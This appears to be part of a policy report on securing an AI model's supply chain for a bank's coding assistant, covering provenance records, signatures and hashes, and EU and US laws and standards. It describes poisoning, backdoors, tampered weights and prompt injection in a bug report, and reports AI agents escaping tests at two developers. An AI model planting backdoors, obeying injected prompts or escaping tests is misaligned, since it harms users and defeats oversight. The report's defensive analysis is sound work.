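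Shared control means that no single person can change the training data, a filter or the released weights. A second person, ideally from another team, confirms that the model about to go live has the same hash as the approved one. Shared control is one of the few measures aimed directly at insiders. It works only if software enforces it and nobody can switch it off, as someone with the owner's token at LiteLLM could. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their proposed controls slow people down and that this keeps companies from adopting them.

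An update creates a new model, so the old evidence does not cover it. The developer has to sign the new files and repeat the tests, and a vendor has to do the same after fine-tuning or compressing the model. Google suggests running tests in a trusted execution environment and signing the results, which would let the bank confirm that a report belongs to the version it has. The bank could refuse automatic updates until it has this evidence, but this would delay security fixes.

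When a developer retires a model, it should cancel the access keys, keep the model's name reserved and tell everyone who built on it. Batzolis and colleagues add that old weights may still contain private data that someone could extract. Deleting every copy would prevent this, but investigators could no longer examine the model if somebody later found a backdoor in models derived from it. Keeping one locked, offline copy with its records seems a reasonable compromise. Most of the frameworks that Batzolis and colleagues compared leave out retirement, and RAND lists it only under design and operation.

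### Who guards the records?

All these measures produce records, which an attacker can forge. Batzolis and colleagues point out that someone could alter provenance data to disguise poisoning, or fake a component list. Very detailed records can also help attackers by revealing how the developer's systems work. A critic could argue that records do not reduce the need for trust and only move it to whoever holds the signing key. For example, the malicious LiteLLM release in October carried a genuine signature.

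The critic is right that some trust is always needed, but it matters where that trust is placed. If a developer keeps its own records, one intruder or executive can rewrite them. If it publishes a hash of each day's records, or deposits the hash with an outside party, any record changed later will no longer match. Someone who wants to deceive the bank must then enter false records from the start, before knowing which questions an inspector will ask. That is harder than editing a file later, though a patient insider could still do it.

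The table follows the bank's assistant along the chain. It assumes that people keep honest records and check them. Its contents are inferred from the methods above, not from a test.

| Infiltration | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's web page poisons the pretraining data | None |
| A contractor slips bad examples into the post-training data | None |
| An intruder edits a dataset after delivery | The hash taken on delivery |
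| An executive has engineers train the model on undeclared data | Attested training, or a proof of training data if the amount is large |
| An intruder swaps the weights on the developer's server | The signed hash of the approved version |
| Someone alters the chat template on the way to the vendor | A signature on the whole release |
| Someone tampers with the compressed copy | An exact rebuild |
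| Someone prepares the full-size weights to turn harmful when compressed | None |
| Malware arrives in a library with a genuine signature | None at first; after a public warning, the component list shows whether the bank is affected |
| A bug report contains a prompt injection | None in advance; a log of the assistant's actions may show it afterwards |
| A stranger takes over the name of a retired model | The signature or hash of the version the bank approved |

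Where the answer is "none", the records are accurate but the poison was already in something people had accepted as genuine. An executive could also exploit this by declaring a dataset that looks harmless but carries a hidden preference, as the answers in *Phantom Transfer* did, and every signature and attestation would still be correct.

For these cases the bank must rely on filters, tests and containment, and the records mainly help to repair the damage. Suppose someone finds a backdoor in the assistant and traces it to one contractor. With complete records, the developer can list the other models trained on this contractor's examples, restore the last snapshot from before those examples were added, and tell the affected customers. Without complete records, it would have to treat every model from the same period as suspect.

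## What do laws and standards require at each stage?

A bank that wants records of how its assistant was built depends on the developer's willingness to keep and share them. Laws can compel a developer to do this, and both sides can use standards to decide what to ask for. The table lists the main laws and standards for each stage of the lifecycle. "Voluntary" means that no law requires a company to follow the document, although a customer can require it in a contract.

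| Instrument | Data and training | Packaging and distribution | Use and updates | Retirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | Measures against poisoned data | Measures against tampered pretrained components | Resistance to manipulated inputs | No specific duty | Binding, pending until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (foundation models) | Public summary of training content | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Keeping the documents current | No specific duty | Binding, in force |
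| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable models) | Security of the model and its infrastructure | The same | Testing and incident reports | No specific duty | Binding, in force |
| EU code of practice, security part | Protection of the weights | Ends if the developer publishes the weights | Protection of unpublished weights | Ends when the developer securely deletes the weights | Voluntary, in force |
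| California SB 53 | Published practices for protecting unreleased weights | No specific duty | Incident reports | No specific duty | Binding, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | No specific duty | Incident reports | No specific duty | Binding, pending until January 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Records of data sources | Supply-chain checks and hashes | Updates and monitoring | Secure disposal | Voluntary, published |
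| NIST AI 100-2 | Names for attacks | Names for attacks | Names for attacks | None | Voluntary, published |

The table leaves out a third state measure, Illinois' SB 315, because its audit requirements and start date still need checking against the final text.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act has separate rules for products and for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Article 15 requires high-risk products, such as software that decides who gets a loan, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

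The article would cover the bank's loan-scoring software but probably not its coding assistant, even though a backdoor in the assistant could put a flaw in the loan software. Its wording also fits attacks by an intruder better than changes secretly ordered by an executive. It does not apply yet because an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

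Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties began in August 2025.

The Act does not define "adequate", so a code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Those who haven't must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The code's security section requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to defend against, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, though the code does not use that scale.

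Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. This rule, like RAND's levels, does not cover the integrity of published copies.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how developers must give technical access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

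The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

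Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. She later said these questions went to about ten companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A second set of questions, about copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies by her count, but to more than 30 according to Euractiv and Mondaq.

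The companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits any reporting duty, because a developer cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their security practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

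On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The requests had led to documents and more questions, but the Commission had not announced any finding or fine.

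Formal proceedings might fail because of the Act's research exemption. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could make this kind of argument by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

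The answer affects more than escaped agents. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have little power over a developer's security until the model is on sale.

The Commission also needs enough specialists to check what developers tell it. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself.

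### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Including modification is important because it extends the requirement to tampering as well as theft.

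The law requires the developer to follow its own framework, but it sets no minimum level of security and requires no independent audit. The developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. It must also report critical safety incidents, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a backdoor before it hurt anyone might not have to report the tampering under this provision.

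The final version of New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and also relies mainly on published frameworks rather than compulsory audits. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A bank could use the frameworks published under either law to compare developers' promises, but not to confirm that developers keep them.

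### A set of duties and a vocabulary

EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, covers more of the lifecycle than any of these laws. It divides 13 principles among five phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. The end-of-life principle requires an organisation to dispose of a model's data and settings securely when it retires the model, and to manage the transfer when it hands the model to somebody else.

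The standard also covers poisoned data that people may discover only after training. It tells developers to record where and when they obtained public training data, so that they can check whether a reported attack affected that data.

NIST AI 100-2, the 2025 terminology by Vassilev and colleagues, defines attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection and discusses defences against them, but it sets no requirements. If a vendor told the bank that it "complies with NIST AI 100-2", the claim would therefore mean very little. The document is still useful for writing contracts, because it helps the bank and the vendor agree on which attacks a promise covers.

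### Does the required evidence come too late?

Batzolis and colleagues argue that developers make the most consequential choices during data collection and training, but governance frameworks call for most evidence near deployment. They examined provisions of the AI Act and two voluntary instruments, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI. They classified each provision as either shaping decisions or producing evidence. Ten of the 11 provisions they assigned to data and model development shaped decisions, while all 22 they assigned to later stages produced evidence.

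This result depends on their classification, which they call interpretive, and some of their choices are questionable. They write that the Act's provisions for general-purpose models produce evidence rather than shape decisions. Yet they place two of these provisions, on training summaries and adversarial testing, in the early group, where they count only one of the 11 provisions as producing evidence. Correcting this would reduce the number that shape decisions from ten to nine, which leaves the pattern intact.

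A larger problem is that they place evidence at the stage when the developer hands it over, which may be long after the decision it describes. They assign Article 11, on technical documentation, to the boundary between model development and distribution. But for high-risk systems, that documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The Act therefore requires evidence about early choices, though usually in a file prepared for a finished product.

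The mapping also omits Article 15, which expressly covers poisoned data, and Article 55's cybersecurity duty, which covers the model and its infrastructure. The Commission can fine developers that breach Articles 53 or 55, so Batzolis and colleagues are wrong to call enforcement "absent" from the early stages. The Commission used its new powers within weeks to request summaries of training data. But those summaries are mainly meant to show whose work a developer used, and would be unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

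A narrower criticism is more convincing. None of these laws routinely requires an outsider to check the data before training begins. Batzolis and colleagues point out that when a data team passes its records to the team that trains the model, no external mechanism verifies that the records are complete. The bank, at the other end of the chain, would be responsible for human oversight and logging if it used the model in a high-risk system, but it would typically know little about the choices made in training. ETSI's standard does cover the early stages, with nine of its 13 principles in the first two phases, but it is voluntary.

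### Should the rules be compulsory?

Opponents of compulsory rules argue that security controls slow researchers down and are expensive, especially for small developers, which have less revenue to cover them. The laws above partly address this by reserving their heaviest duties for large companies or very capable models.

Publishing a detailed account of a developer's filters or access controls would help an attacker plan how to get around them. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect their cybersecurity. The EU can receive sensitive details confidentially, but this gives attackers a reason to steal the regulator's files.

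Critics also say that official standards take too long to write. The EU postponed Article 15 largely because the technical standards meant to explain the high-risk rules were late. A rule that prescribed a particular backdoor scanner could be out of date before it took effect. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading AI companies want industry to take the lead in writing safety standards. Their engineers know the systems best, but the companies would then help decide how much security they have to pay for.

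The case for compulsion is that a developer bears only part of the harm from an infiltrated model. Suppose a control costs $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious infiltration from 2% to 1%. An infiltration would cost the developer $100 million and its customers $900 million. The expected saving is

for the developer: 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

for everyone: 0.01 × $1,000 million = $10 million.

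The control would benefit society more than it costs, but buying it would lose the developer $4 million a year. Customers could pay more for a safer model, but they can't easily tell which one is safer. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the size of a penalty matters. Even if the developer were certain to be fined once, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not change its decision. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million. That would outweigh the $4 million if the chance of a fine were above about 1.3%.

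That chance depends on whether a regulator can discover the violation. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

Compulsory rules are therefore best suited to duties that cost little and that inspectors can check. The law could require developers to report stolen or altered weights even when nobody has been hurt, keep the data records that ETSI describes, and deposit a hash of those records with an outside party before training. Such rules would leave the choice of filters and scanners to standards, which can change faster than laws.
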